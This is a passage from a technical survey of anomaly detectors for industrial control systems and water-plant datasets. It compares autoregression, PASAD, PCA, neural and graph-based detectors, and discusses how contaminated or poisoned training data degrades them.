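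*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) ranks four ways of splitting data into training and test sets, from least to most strict. The first shuffles the rows, the second keeps blocks of time intact, and the third repeatedly trains on the past and tests on what follows. The fourth trains on the first 75% of each class and tests on the rest. Even this split was not enough for one dataset in which each class was recorded in a separate session, because a model can score well by telling the sessions apart.

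Splitting the data by time can still let information from the test data leak into the detector. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* attributes such leaks to windows that overlap the boundary, scaling fitted to the whole dataset, and alarm thresholds or model settings chosen using the test data. Ozbek and colleagues trained their sequence model on the first 70% of the normal file, used the next 15% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the last 15%. They built the windows separately inside each part, so none crossed a boundary.

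### Attacks in the normal record

All these steps assume that the record contains only normal operation. An intruder may have been active during the recording, or someone may have merged attack data into the archive by mistake.

A detector trained only on data labelled normal cannot discover from that data alone that some of it was recorded during an attack. A classifier trained on both normal and attack data would at least have correctly labelled attacks to compare with the mislabelled ones, but here every row has the same label and training fits the model to them all. Suppose a false inflow reading of zero appears throughout an afternoon in which the tank fills. The model learns that a tank can fill with no inflow, and later residuals for that combination will be small. Testing the model on a held-back part of the record does not help if that part contains the same attack, because the low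 errors there will be mistaken for good performance.

In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues measured how contaminated training data affects detectors on SWaT. They trained eleven detectors on normal data after adding randomly chosen attack rows, adding the attack rows closest to the average normal state, or adding limited random noise to some normal rows. They contaminated the data by 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training set. For the full set, 1% is about 2,800 rows, or 46 minutes of readings.

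The validation and test data stayed uncontaminated. For each trained model, the team chose the threshold with the best F1 score on labelled validation data, then applied it unchanged to the test data. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines recall (here the share of attack rows that the detector flags) with precision (the share of flagged rows that belong to attacks). Each figure below is an average over three runs, and the last column gives the largest fall across all twelve combinations of method and amount.

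| Detector | What it measures | F1, clean | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding 30 rows | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one row | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Local outlier factor | Density relative to nearby training rows | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detection | Spread of angles to nearby rows | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest row | 0.848 | 0.648 |
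| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around the data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis | Error in rebuilding a row from a few dimensions | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histograms | Rarity of each channel's value | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | Distance from clusters, and their size | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | How few random cuts isolate a row | 0.733 | 0.000 |
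| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a centre computed without outliers | 0.726 | 0.126 |

The three methods that compare a reading with its neighbours did worst. With 1% of random attack rows in the training set, the local outlier factor fell from 0.876 to about 0.40, nearest neighbours from 0.848 to 0.34 and angle-based detection from 0.874 to 0.31. A few attack rows are enough to cause this because they give later attack rows close neighbours. Each of these methods missed more than about 70% of attack rows in at least one setting.

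The LSTM autoencoder, the best detector on clean data, fell to 0.44 with 1% attack rows. The simpler autoencoder declined gradually, to about 0.57 with 10%. Attack rows close to the average normal state usually did less harm in small amounts, but at 10% they badly degraded the neighbour-based methods. Noise had little effect on any detector, but the team tested only one level.

Principal component analysis, the one-class SVM, histograms and the isolation forest summarise the whole dataset, so a small share of bad rows barely affects them. However, their accuracy is lower to begin with. The isolation forest lost no accuracy when bad rows were added, but it missed 42% of attack rows even with clean training data. Ozbek and colleagues favour principal component analysis and the SVM as a compromise between accuracy, stability and training time.

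Because of the random split, the added attack rows and the test attack rows come from the same attacks and may be seconds apart for every detector except the LSTM autoencoder. The results therefore apply best to an attack that continues after training, and they may overstate how much the added rows harm detection of a different attack. The LSTM autoencoder has a separate test set in time order, but its added rows are sampled from the whole attack period and may overlap with the half used for its test.

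The data may not have been entirely clean to begin with. The pool has 449,919 rows, 12.14% of them attacks, which matches the size and attack share of the file from SWaT's four attack days. If the normal rows come from those days, they include recovery periods after attacks.

The study used one dataset and did not tune all detectors equally. Its thresholds depended on correctly labelled attacks, which a plant rarely has, and an intruder who can alter the historian could also corrupt the validation data. The study did not test an attacker who optimises the contamination against a particular detector. Ozbek and colleagues cite 2009 work in which Rubinstein and colleagues used deliberate poisoning to distort detectors based on principal component analysis, so that method's stability in this study does not guarantee that it would withstand a skilled attacker.

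### Detectors that keep learning

Some detectors continue to train on new readings while in service, for example to follow drift, which gives an attacker a way to change the model without access to the archive. CONCORDIA's *Anomaly detection for industrial control systems (ICS)* summarises a 2021 study of this problem by Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai. The attacker controls one or more sensors and gradually shifts what the detector learns as normal until it accepts the planned attack. Along the way, the attacker must avoid raising alarms and keep the detector from flagging genuine normal data. The team tested an autoencoder on data from a real industrial control system and proposed several countermeasures. Ozbek and colleagues instead studied detectors trained once from an archive.

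### Checking where the data came from

Ozbek and colleagues call for integrity controls on training data but do not prescribe a procedure. They list where errors or tampering can enter: historian exports, archived sensor records, engineering workstations, alarm logs, operators' annotations and automated preprocessing. They also recommend testing a detector with contaminated training data before choosing it.

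The SWaT recording is a practical model for one of these checks. Goh and colleagues required everyone to log any action on the plant and took the labels from that log. Their historian also exported fields for questionable, annotated and substituted values, but they dropped these fields as redundant. In a working plant, the fields could help identify readings that someone had replaced.

Statistical cleaning is also difficult because, according to *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), most methods designed to tolerate contamination require the exact share of contaminated data in advance. An owner who suspects an unnoticed intrusion does not know that share.

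*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* checks training data against process invariants before accepting it. In federated learning, several plants train a shared detector by exchanging model updates while keeping their readings private. The test accepted all 25 batches of honest data from SWaT, WADI and BATADAL. On SWaT and BATADAL, it rejected every fabricated batch that broke the relations between channels.

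The team also tested poisoning that replayed recorded attack data as normal. With nine invariants, the check prevented 78% of the resulting loss in recall for the targeted attacks. The check works only if a plant trains on the same batch it submitted for checking. The invariants also have to come from a record known to be clean, and the nine detect only 20 of SWaT's 35 attacks, so an attack that breaks none of them could remain in the training data.

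## Modelling one sensor over time

The simplest model-free detectors examine each sensor separately. They learn how one signal, such as a tank's level, normally changes over time, and raise an alarm when new readings don't fit that pattern. Autoregression predicts the next reading from the last few. PASAD compares a long stretch of recent readings with stretches from the training record.

### Autoregression

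An autoregressive model predicts the next reading as a weighted sum of recent ones:

ŷₖ₊₁ = α₀ + α₁yₖ + α₂yₖ₋₁ + … + αₚyₖ₊₁₋ₚ

Here yₖ is the reading at time step k, ŷₖ₊₁ is the prediction for the next step, and the α values are weights. The order p is the number of past readings in the sum.

A model of order 2 for a tank level might have weights 1.8 and −0.8, with α₀ equal to zero. If the last two readings were 2.00 and then 2.02 metres, the model predicts 1.8 × 2.02 − 0.8 × 2.00 = 2.036 metres. If the sensor then reports 2.05 metres, the residual is 0.014 metres.

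These weights are equivalent to adding 0.8 times the last change to the last reading, which gives 2.02 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 2.036. So the model predicts that a rising level will keep rising a little more slowly and that a steady level will stay where it is.

The weights come from the training record. Every run of p readings, together with the reading that followed it, is one example. Least squares, the standard fitting method, selects the weights with the smallest sum of squared residuals over all examples, and a formula gives them directly:

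α = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

Each row of X contains a 1 and the p readings of one example, and y lists the readings that followed. To prevent overfitting, Urbina and colleagues suggest choosing the order p with Akaike's information criterion, which rewards a close fit but penalises each extra weight.

Hadziosmanovic, Sommer and colleagues (*Through the eye of the PLC*, 2014) applied autoregression to continuous signals, such as levels and pressures, from two water treatment plants that serve about a million people. Their detector raised an alarm if a reading left its permitted range or differed too much from the prediction. They focused more on how closely the models followed the real signals than on detection rates.

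Autoregression detects sudden changes best. Suppose the level has been steady at 2.00 metres when a faulty sensor jumps to 2.50 and stays there. The model above predicts 2.00, so the first residual is 0.50. It next predicts 1.8 × 2.50 − 0.8 × 2.00 = 2.90, so the second residual is −0.40. After those two steps it predicts 2.50 and the residual is zero, because the model uses only reported readings and both of its inputs are now wrong. A slow change may never produce a large enough residual to stand out, which is why Urbina and colleagues recommend alarm rules that add up small residuals over time.

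The model also has no information about commands. When the PLC opens the inlet valve and a steady level starts to rise by 0.02 metres per step, autoregression predicts no change and leaves a residual of 0.02 metres, even though the plant is working normally. The mass-balance equation for the tank has a similar form but includes the flows, so it would have predicted the rise. An autoregressive detector therefore needs a threshold high enough to tolerate normal switching, and small false changes can stay below that threshold.

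Despite these limits, linear autoregression fitted by formula can compete with much larger models. In *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back*, Yugay, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that it matched or outperformed recent neural networks on general anomaly-detection benchmarks. They attribute most of the gain to the formula, which always finds the best weights, whereas step-by-step training can be unstable.

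They also give a theoretical reason, which assumes that the readings are evenly spaced and come from a stationary Gaussian process, meaning that they jointly follow a normal distribution whose properties do not change over time. The squared residual then ranks readings by how improbable they are given the last p readings, so a more complicated model of the same readings cannot improve the ranking. A tank level that a pump drives up and down between two limits fits this assumption poorly. The result is a good reason to include autoregression in any comparison, but it is weak evidence about attacks on plants because the single-signal benchmarks came from sources such as internet companies' servers, cloud services and medical sensors.

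### PASAD

Aoudi and colleagues expected a simple linear prediction to miss changes that stay within a signal's noise. Their detector, PASAD, instead tests whether recent readings still resemble those from the training period. It uses singular spectrum analysis, which separates the regular part of a time series from its noise. Control loops repeat the same cycles, so much of their signal is regular.

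**Embedding.** PASAD cuts the N training readings into overlapping windows of L readings, each starting one reading later than the one before. This gives K = N − L + 1 windows. With six level readings (2.00, 2.02, 2.03, 2.05, 2.06 and 2.08 metres) and L = 3, there are four windows, which form the columns of the trajectory matrix X:

| Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.03 | 2.05 |
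| 2.02 | 2.03 | 2.05 | 2.06 |
| 2.03 | 2.05 | 2.06 | 2.08 |

Each window is a point in a space with L dimensions.

**Singular value decomposition**, a standard matrix calculation, finds L patterns, each L readings long. The patterns are the eigenvectors of XXᵀ, and each eigenvalue measures how much of the training signal its pattern accounts for. PASAD keeps the r patterns with the largest eigenvalues and discards the rest as noise. A steady oscillation around zero, for example, needs only two patterns however long the window is. The number r is the statistical dimension of the signal. To choose it, a developer plots the eigenvalues, which typically start high and then level off into a flat tail, and counts those above the tail.

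The r patterns become the columns of a matrix U. PASAD projects any window x by computing Uᵀx, a list of r numbers that measure how strongly each pattern is present in x. The centre of the training cluster is c̃ = Uᵀc, where c is the average of all the training windows.

**Distance.** Each new reading completes a new window x, and its score is the squared distance from the centre:

D = ‖c̃ − Uᵀx‖²

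PASAD raises an alarm when D reaches the threshold θ. The regular part of the window is UUᵀx, which has L numbers, but PASAD can get the same distances from the shorter list Uᵀx because the patterns are perpendicular and have length 1. Aoudi and colleagues call this the isometry trick. With windows of 5,000 readings and 10 patterns, the detector compares 10 numbers instead of 5,000.

The developer has four values to set. The last column shows those for one level sensor at SWaT, which records a reading every second.

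| Parameter | Meaning | Usual choice | SWaT level sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Training readings | Enough to contain the regular signal | 30,000 (8.3 hours) |
| L | Readings per window | Half of N, and never more | 5,000 (83 minutes) |
| r | Patterns kept | Eigenvalues above the flat tail | 10 |
| θ | Alarm threshold | Just above the highest normal score | About 3,000,000 |

Aoudi and colleagues take the threshold from normal readings recorded after the training period and add a small margin, whereas *IPAL* describes it as the largest distance in training. In one simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, they set the threshold from the first 40 hours and saw only a few false alarms over about 28 days.

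The score depends on a whole window of readings, so a single odd reading barely affects it, but a small change that persists gradually fills the window and raises the score. Aoudi and colleagues tested this with five attacks on the Tennessee Eastman process. Three were meant to degrade production slowly while keeping the readings roughly within their normal range, and two were meant to push the reactor to an unsafe pressure. PASAD detected all five, including two that caused no visible change in the signal it monitored. The two pressure attacks took about eight hours to reach the safety limits, and PASAD raised the alarm long before that. In one of the slow attacks, the score later fell back below the threshold while the attack continued, probably because the controller was compensating for it.

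PASAD's designers also compared it with autoregression. Both methods detected a damaging attack, but only PASAD detected a slow one. The comparison was small and used attacks that the designers had created themselves. They also chose PASAD's settings separately for each experiment. Across the five attacks, r ranged from 3 to 43, and on one sensor it was 26 for one attack and 43 for another. A plant owner has to choose one value without knowing which attack is coming.

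PASAD's resistance to noise also limits what it can detect. Its score ignores any part of a window that the r patterns cannot express, so the score may hardly change when a sensor's readings start to scatter more than usual. This makes PASAD a weak test of statistical consistency. It is also only an indirect test of temporal consistency, because the distance from an average window does not show whether one reading could physically follow another.

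### Detection rates on public data

Aoudi and colleagues reported that PASAD detected the great majority of SWaT's attacks, but they judged this from graphs and gave no rates. Erba and Tippenhauer later ran the published code on the same level sensor with the same N, L and r, but had to estimate the threshold from the original graph. On the original SWaT data, PASAD flagged 63% of attack time, with a false-positive rate of 0.09.

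A recall of 0.63 is respectable for a single sensor, since the labels cover attacks throughout the plant and some may never affect this tank. But PASAD also flagged 9% of normal time, which is more than two hours of false alarms a day, and only about half of the time it flagged fell during attacks. Some of these false alarms may be lingering effects of attacks, because PASAD's window still contains attack readings for up to 83 minutes after an attack ends, and SWaT's labels count the plant's recovery as normal operation.

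Erba and Tippenhauer left out the other SWaT signal from the original paper, a pH sensor, because drift had made the detector perform poorly on it. After an attack, the pH had left its normal range and not returned to its set point, so the detector's score stayed above the threshold.

They also tested the autoregressive detector that Urbina and colleagues described, rebuilding it because the code was not public. They used a version of BATADAL with readings every 15 minutes and no concealment in the attack data. The model had order 20, so it predicted each reading from the previous five hours, and a cumulative-sum rule raised the alarms. On one pressure sensor, the detector flagged 28% of attack time, with a false-positive rate of about 0.01, or roughly one reading a day. About four in five flagged readings belonged to attacks.

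This sensor revealed the most attacks on its own, 8 of 14, so the result shows roughly what the best single sensor could do. An owner could not have identified that sensor without attack data. The figures also do not show whether PASAD or autoregression is better, because the plants, attacks and thresholds all differ. Recall for both methods fell close to zero under some kinds of false readings.

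### Training data, computing cost and the source of an alarm

A single-sensor model needs little training data because it has few parameters to fit. An autoregressive model of order 20, for example, has only 21. PASAD trained on about eight hours of data from one SWaT level sensor, while detectors that cover the whole plant typically train on a week of data from 51 channels.

Aoudi and Almgren (2020), in *A Scalable Specification-Agnostic Multi-Sensor Anomaly Detection System for IIoT Environments*, recommend training on at least one full cycle of the signal and preferably several. They note that sampling less often can keep the number of readings small. The length of a cycle can be hard to know in advance. Almgren, Aoudi and colleagues (2018), in *The Nuts and Bolts of Deploying Process-Level IDS in Industrial Control Systems*, trained PASAD on eight days of data from a paper factory and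 discovered during the test that this did not cover a full cycle.

Training is quick, although PASAD needs far more computation than autoregression. Fitting an autoregressive model of order p to T readings takes roughly T × p² operations, which is 12 million for 30,000 readings and p = 20. PASAD's decomposition, which the developer runs once, offline, takes roughly L² × K operations, or about 600 billion with the SWaT settings. Checking a new reading then takes about r × L multiplications, or 50,000. In the paper factory, PASAD needed about 160 kilobytes of memory and ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

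Each alarm also comes from a known sensor, so an operator knows where to start looking. Aoudi and colleagues say that machine-learning detectors that combine many variables make it harder to locate an attack. But the sensor that triggers the alarm may not be the one under attack. In one of their tests, the attacker falsified one sensor's readings and PASAD detected the attack in another's signal, because the controller had reacted to the false value and disturbed the process.

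An owner with limited computing power also has to decide which sensors to monitor. At the paper factory, a single machine had more than 1,300 registers, the memory locations that hold its values. Almgren and colleagues monitored just one, which they chose after talking with their contact at the factory. Choosing a sensor may therefore require someone who understands the process, even when the method needs no equations for it.

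### Why these methods ignore relations between sensors

Neither autoregression nor PASAD can test spatial consistency, because each models only one channel. Adding a second model for the inflow does not help, because a rising tank level and zero inflow are each normal on their own, and neither model contains the rule that a tank cannot fill without inflow.

Aoudi and Almgren extended PASAD to many sensors with M-PASAD, mainly to save computing time and memory. M-PASAD first puts all the signals on a common scale by subtracting each sensor's training mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then learns one set of patterns from the windows of all the sensors together. During operation, it combines the n scaled readings at each moment into a single number:

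w = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

The rest works as in PASAD, with windows made of these combined values. With up to 1,000 sensors, M-PASAD trained about ten times faster than separate copies of PASAD. It detected both attacks in a test that monitored all 41 Tennessee Eastman sensors at once. One attack was slow and the other damaging, and the slow one needed a longer window.

The combined number w preserves little of how the sensors relate to one another. If the inflow is one standard deviation above its mean and the level is exactly average, w = √(1² + 0²) = 1. It is also 1 if the inflow is one standard deviation below its mean, or if the inflow is average and the level is one standard deviation above its mean. M-PASAD can therefore detect that the sensors as a group are behaving unusually, but many contradictions between individual sensors leave w unchanged. Its alarms also no longer identify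 which sensor is behaving unusually.

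## Modelling how sensors move together

Detecting a contradiction between two channels requires a model fitted to both at once. Such models range from a single matrix calculation to neural networks with millions of weights. They differ in which relations they can represent, how long they take to train and how much an operator can learn from an alarm.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds a few directions along which normal readings vary most and describes each row of readings by its position along them. If x is a row of scaled readings, m is the average row in training and the columns of V are the directions, then the rebuilt row is:

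x̂ = m + VVᵀ(x − m)

The residual is x − x̂, with one value per channel. PCA picks the directions that minimise the sum of squared residuals over the training record, and a standard matrix calculation finds them in one step.

For example, a record might have two channels: an inlet valve, which is 0 when closed and 1 when open, and the inflow, scaled from 0 to 1. If the plant spends half its time in each state, the normal rows are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the average row is (0.5, 0.5). Both normal rows lie on one diagonal line through the average, so PCA with one component rebuilds them exactly. But it rebuilds (0, 1), a closed valve with full inflow, as (0.5, 0.5). Both residuals are 0.5 in size, so the contradiction can be detected, but it isn't possible to tell from the residuals which reading is false.

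Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, used PCA as a baseline for their neural networks. They kept half as many principal components as there were channels and reached an F1 score of 0.817 on SWaT. They then applied PCA to windows of consecutive rows, so that the residuals also reflected changes over time. With seven rows taken five seconds apart, F1 rose to 0.879, slightly higher than for any of their neural networks. They suggest that many relations between SWaT's channels are linear.

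Windows also helped on WADI, where F1 rose from 0.54 with one row to 0.68 with eight. But on BATADAL, F1 fell from 0.875 with one row to 0.479 with ten. BATADAL has only 8,761 training rows, one per hour, so a ten-row window covers ten hours and gives PCA many more values to fit from a short record, which may explain the fall.

### Autoencoders and convolutional networks

An autoencoder also compresses and rebuilds its input, but it can represent relations that are not linear. Its encoder, f, does the compressing and its decoder, g, the rebuilding. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the reconstruction loss:

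L = average over training windows of ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

Kravchik and Shabtai's autoencoder takes a window of rows, can add random noise to it, expands it in a wider layer, compresses it to half the input size and rebuilds it. They got much better results when the loss covered the whole window rather than only the last few rows. They also tried more elaborate designs, but the simplest worked best. A variational autoencoder, which forces the compressed numbers to follow a chosen probability distribution, scored 0.745 on single BATADAL rows, against 0.879 for the plain version.

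Their other network was a one-dimensional convolutional network, which slides short filters along the time axis and forecasts later rows from earlier ones. When they modelled each channel separately, the network relied mostly on the most recent readings, so it caught only abrupt changes. Autoregression has the same weakness. Forecasting further ahead revealed more attacks but caused more false alarms. Modelling the channels of one PLC, or of several related PLCs, together made detection more complete.

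| Method | F1 on SWaT | F1 on BATADAL |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, one row | 0.817 | 0.875 |
| PCA, seven rows | 0.879 | 0.600 |
| Autoencoder | 0.844 | 0.919 |
| Convolutional network | 0.871 | 0.833 |
| Autoencoder on frequencies | 0.873 | 0.937 |

The last row comes from a variant that replaces each signal with the strength of its two or three main frequencies over time. This can expose a slow attack that hardly changes any single reading, but it makes short spikes harder to see. Kravchik and Shabtai used the test data to help choose the channels, which probably raised all these scores.

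PCA was by far the fastest to train, taking 0.06 seconds on BATADAL data with single rows as input. The autoencoder took 0.27 seconds for each pass through the same data and needed many passes. An eight-layer convolutional network with 18-row windows took 0.88 seconds per pass. The autoencoder's size grew from 67 kilobytes for one-row windows to 21 megabytes for 18-row windows.

All three methods produce a residual for each channel, which helps locate an attack. In SWaT's first attack, the attacker opened the inlet valve of a tank that was already full. The convolutional network flagged the valve, the inflow, the tank level and the outlet pump. An operator can tell from this which tank to check, but still has to work out which of the four caused the others to change.

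### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes rows in order and carries a summary of the past from one row to the next:

hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Rhₜ₋₁ + b)

x̂ₜ₊₁ = Uhₜ + c

Here hₜ is the summary after row t. W, R and U are weight matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. Training reduces the average squared difference between the forecast x̂ₜ₊₁ and the real next row. The long short-term memory (LSTM) network, the most common variety, adds learned gates that control how much of the old summary it keeps.

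Kim and colleagues (2020) built a detector for SWaT from a recurrent sequence-to-sequence network, in which one part summarises past rows and another forecasts the next ones. Training took two hours on six graphics processors. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues tested a reimplementation in *GeCos Replacing Experts* (2025). It raised an alarm during 27 of SWaT's 36 attacks, close to the 29 that Kim and colleagues had reported, but it flagged only 11% of attack time and had an F1 of 0.175. Operators may not mind short alarms as long as every attack triggers one. The detector did worse on other plants, detecting 2 of 14 attacks on BATADAL. Wolsing and colleagues also point out that it gives one score for the whole process, so its alarms do not show where to look.

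MAD-GAN, another recurrent detector, trains two LSTM networks against each other. One learns to generate realistic process data, and the other learns to tell it from real data. The anomaly score combines the reconstruction error with the second network's output.

### Transformers

A transformer scores every pair of rows in its input, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and replaces each row with a weighted average of all of them. This operation, called attention, lets a reading depend directly on a much earlier one, without a summary carried from row to row.

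Tuli, Casale and Jennings (2022), in *TranAD*, adapted the transformer to anomaly detection. Their network has two encoders and two decoders, and it reconstructs the current window in two phases from that window and the whole sequence up to that point. *Is it worth it?* (2022), a comparison of six detectors, describes the first phase as a rough reconstruction whose errors become a "focus score". In the second phase, the network takes this score as an additional input, which directs it to the places where the first reconstruction was poor. The basic loss is the reconstruction error ‖X − X̂‖², where X is the window and X̂ its reconstruction, and this error also serves as the anomaly score. To make small deviations stand out, training also sets the two decoders against each other, with one learning to reduce the error in the second phase and the other learning to increase it.

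TranAD's results on water plants are poor and unstable. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, list an average F1 of 0.50 on SWaT, with a standard deviation of 0.23 between runs. Training TranAD twice on the same data may therefore produce two detectors of very different quality.

### Learning a graph of sensors

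The networks above mix all channels together, which makes it hard to see which relations they have learned. A graph neural network makes the relations explicit by treating each sensor as a node and using links between nodes to determine which sensors contribute to which forecast. Engineers could draw the links from the plant's plans, but the graph deviation network (GDN), introduced in *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Deng and Hooi, 2021), learns them from data.

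GDN gives each sensor i an embedding vᵢ, a list of numbers that describes how the sensor behaves. The embeddings start out random, and training changes them together with the rest of the weights. GDN measures how similar two sensors are by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

similarity = (vᵢ · vⱼ) ÷ (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖)

Each sensor is then linked to the k sensors with the most similar embeddings. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers: (1, 0) for a tank's level, (0.8, 0.6) for its inflow and (0, 1) for a chlorine sensor. The similarity would be 0.8 between level and inflow and 0 between level and chlorine, so with k = 1 the level's forecast would use the inflow but not the chlorine.

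*A Study of Joint Graph Inference and Forecasting* (2021) gives the forecasting step:

hᵢ = ReLU(Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W zⱼ)

The sum covers sensor i and its linked neighbours. zⱼ is the recent window of readings from sensor j, W is a weight matrix that all sensors share, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The attention weights αᵢⱼ are calculated from the embeddings and windows of both sensors. Further layers turn the hᵢ of all sensors into x̂ₜ, a forecast of the next row xₜ, and training reduces the average of ‖x̂ₜ − xₜ‖². Training uses no labels for the links, so the network learns links that help it forecast.

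An alarm from GDN identifies the sensor with the largest forecasting error and the neighbours that the forecast relied on. This is useful only if the links between sensors make physical sense, and sometimes they do not. Lee and colleagues examined four SWaT channels that normally move together and found that GDN missed some of the links between them. The channels were a valve and a pressure sensor in the third stage, and a pump and a flow meter in the sixth, which supplies the water for cleaning the third stage's filters.

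Other researchers obtain the graph separately from the forecasting. In *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025), a search for cause-and-effect links took 23 minutes on SWaT and produced 127 links between 51 channels. Nobody has a complete list of the true links in SWaT, so the search's accuracy was tested on artificial systems with known structure, where it found 87.4% of the links.

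*PhaseNet++*, by Bommireddy, Bandaru and colleagues (2026), uses a formula to calculate the graph of links between sensors. It splits each sensor's window into frequencies and compares the phase of each frequency, which is its position within its cycle, between pairs of sensors. A link is strong if the phase difference is the same at all frequencies. Bommireddy and colleagues intend this to capture stable delays, such as the time between a pump starting and the flow rising. But a fixed delay changes the phase of high frequencies more than that of low ones, so the formula favours sensors that move at the same moment. The network has 5.3 million weights and took about seven hours to train on one graphics processor. It reached an F1 of 0.91 on SWaT, but the normal part of the test data came from the undisturbed week, so the test did not include the recovery periods between attacks.

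### Adding plant knowledge to the graph

Lee and colleagues address GDN's missing links by giving the network part of the plant's process diagram, namely which stage each sensor belongs to and which stages are directly connected to that one. They give each sensor two embeddings, one for influencing others and one for being influenced, because inflow affects the tank level differently than the level affects inflow. They then build three graphs. The first can link any sensors, as in GDN, the second only sensors in the same stage, and the third only sensors in neighbouring stages. They set the similarity of every forbidden pair to minus infinity so that the pair never ranks among the most similar.

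A convolutional network first processes each sensor's history. Each graph has its own attention network, and a final layer combines the results into a forecast. The loss is the average squared forecasting error, as in GDN.

| Detector | F1 on SWaT | F1 on WADI |
|---|---|---|
| MAD-GAN (recurrent) | 0.721 | 0.254 |
| TranAD (transformer) | 0.500 | 0.252 |
| GDN (learned graph) | 0.728 | 0.421 |
| Lee and colleagues, without plant knowledge | 0.777 | 0.592 |
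| Lee and colleagues, with plant knowledge | 0.823 | 0.649 |

The reported scores use the alarm threshold that gave the highest F1, which a plant cannot find without recorded attacks. The figures for MAD-GAN, TranAD and GDN come from an earlier paper by other researchers. Even so, the table shows that plant knowledge accounts for only about half of the improvement over GDN on SWaT and about a quarter on WADI. The rest comes from other changes to the network.

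In one attack on SWaT, the attacker raised the reading of a water-quality sensor in the fifth stage, while a flow meter in the fourth stage, which normally follows a similar pattern, stayed steady. Networks given the diagram, which shows that the two stages are connected, forecast a normal value for the water-quality sensor, so the false reading left a large residual. The forecast of the network without the diagram followed the false reading more closely, and it missed the attack.

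This detector is not strictly model-free, because an engineer decides which links are possible in two of the three graphs, and someone has to update the stage list whenever the plant changes. The strength of every link still comes from data, and nobody has to write an equation. The manual work is much less than a full model requires, because the information is already in the process diagram. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, an undated KASTEL project description, presents work by researchers in Karlsruhe and at Carnegie Mellon University that goes further and allows only links that match existing physical connections. It reports fewer parameters and detection comparable to leading methods, but gives no figures.

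### A classifier trained on altered control programs

Chen, Poskitt and Sun (2018), in *Learning from Mutants*, trained on both normal behaviour and abnormal behaviour, which they produced by simulating SWaT with altered PLC programs. A typical alteration replaced "greater than" with "greater than or equal to".

Their classifier is a support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary between two classes. Its input is a pair of snapshots of SWaT's five tank levels, taken 250 milliseconds apart, so each example has ten numbers. The pair shows how the levels are related and how they are changing. They label a pair from an altered program abnormal only if the original program, started from the same levels, produces a different result. Otherwise the alteration has had no effect yet, and they discard the pair.

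The decision function is:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

The xᵢ are selected training examples. Their weights aᵢ are positive for normal examples and negative for abnormal ones, and γ controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. A pair is classified as normal if f(x) is positive. This curved boundary classified 91% of held-out pairs correctly, misjudging 0.7% of normal pairs and 17% of abnormal ones, while straight-line boundaries classified only 63% correctly. The method gives no residual in physical units, so an alarm shows that the levels are changing abnormally but not which tank is responsible.

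Most of the work is in producing the examples. Of 700 altered simulators, only 91 changed the process. Accuracy was 63% with 23 simulators that changed it.

The classifier detected 85% of 55 simulated attacks. Fifteen of them reproduced attacks on the real SWaT plant, and the classifier eventually detected all of these. In thirteen, it flagged at least 88% of the pairs recorded after the attack began. In the other two, the attacker changed a level reading by one millimetre per second, and the classifier flagged only 63% and 57%. Chen and colleagues assumed that the historian recorded the true levels, so none of the simulated attacks tried to hide from the detector.

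Erba and Tippenhauer class this method as model-free, but it depends on a simulator with equations for the water flow. Without one, the owner would have to run faulty control programs on the real plant, which could damage it. The method also needs pairs of readings 250 milliseconds apart, which a historian that stores one row per second can't supply.

### Mined rules and the problem of labels

Feng and colleagues (2019) extract rules that a person can read. Their method turns the readings into true-or-false statements and searches the normal record for combinations that always hold. A typical rule of this kind for SWaT is "if the inlet valve is open, the inflow is above 0.1". The detector raises an alarm when a row breaks a rule, and the broken rule explains the alarm.

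Wolsing and colleagues also ran this method, which took 9.5 hours to train on SWaT. It raised alarms during 31 of the 36 attacks, roughly twice as many as automatically extracted invariants flagged in the audit by Cho and colleagues. But it also raised 182 separate false alarms on SWaT and 865 on BATADAL. With so many alarms, some will coincide with attacks by chance.

Rules can also describe the control logic. *SRLR* (2025) searches for formulas that reproduce the PLCs' decisions. From SWaT's normal data, it recovered 15 rules in about four hours. They predict the state of actuators, such as a dosing pump, from the sensor readings. The rules can reveal a pump that runs when its PLC should have stopped it, if the search recovered the right rule for that pump.

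Methods based on statements or events need discrete labels, so a developer has to divide continuous readings into ranges. Suppose a tank's level lies between 0.5 and 2.5 metres, divided into four equal ranges. A fall from 1.45 to 1.05 metres stays within one range, so the model registers no change, but a rise from 1.49 to 1.51 metres crosses a boundary and looks like an event.

Lenz, Raab and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University ran into this problem in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (2026). They wanted a single model for both network traffic and process data, and they used process mining, which reconstructs a process as a sequence of labelled steps. Early versions detected both types of attack about as well as detectors that cover only one. They then compared several ways of dividing readings into ranges. Quantiles put an equal number of readings in each range,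 k-means clustering groups similar readings, and the Jenks method places boundaries to minimise differences within each range.

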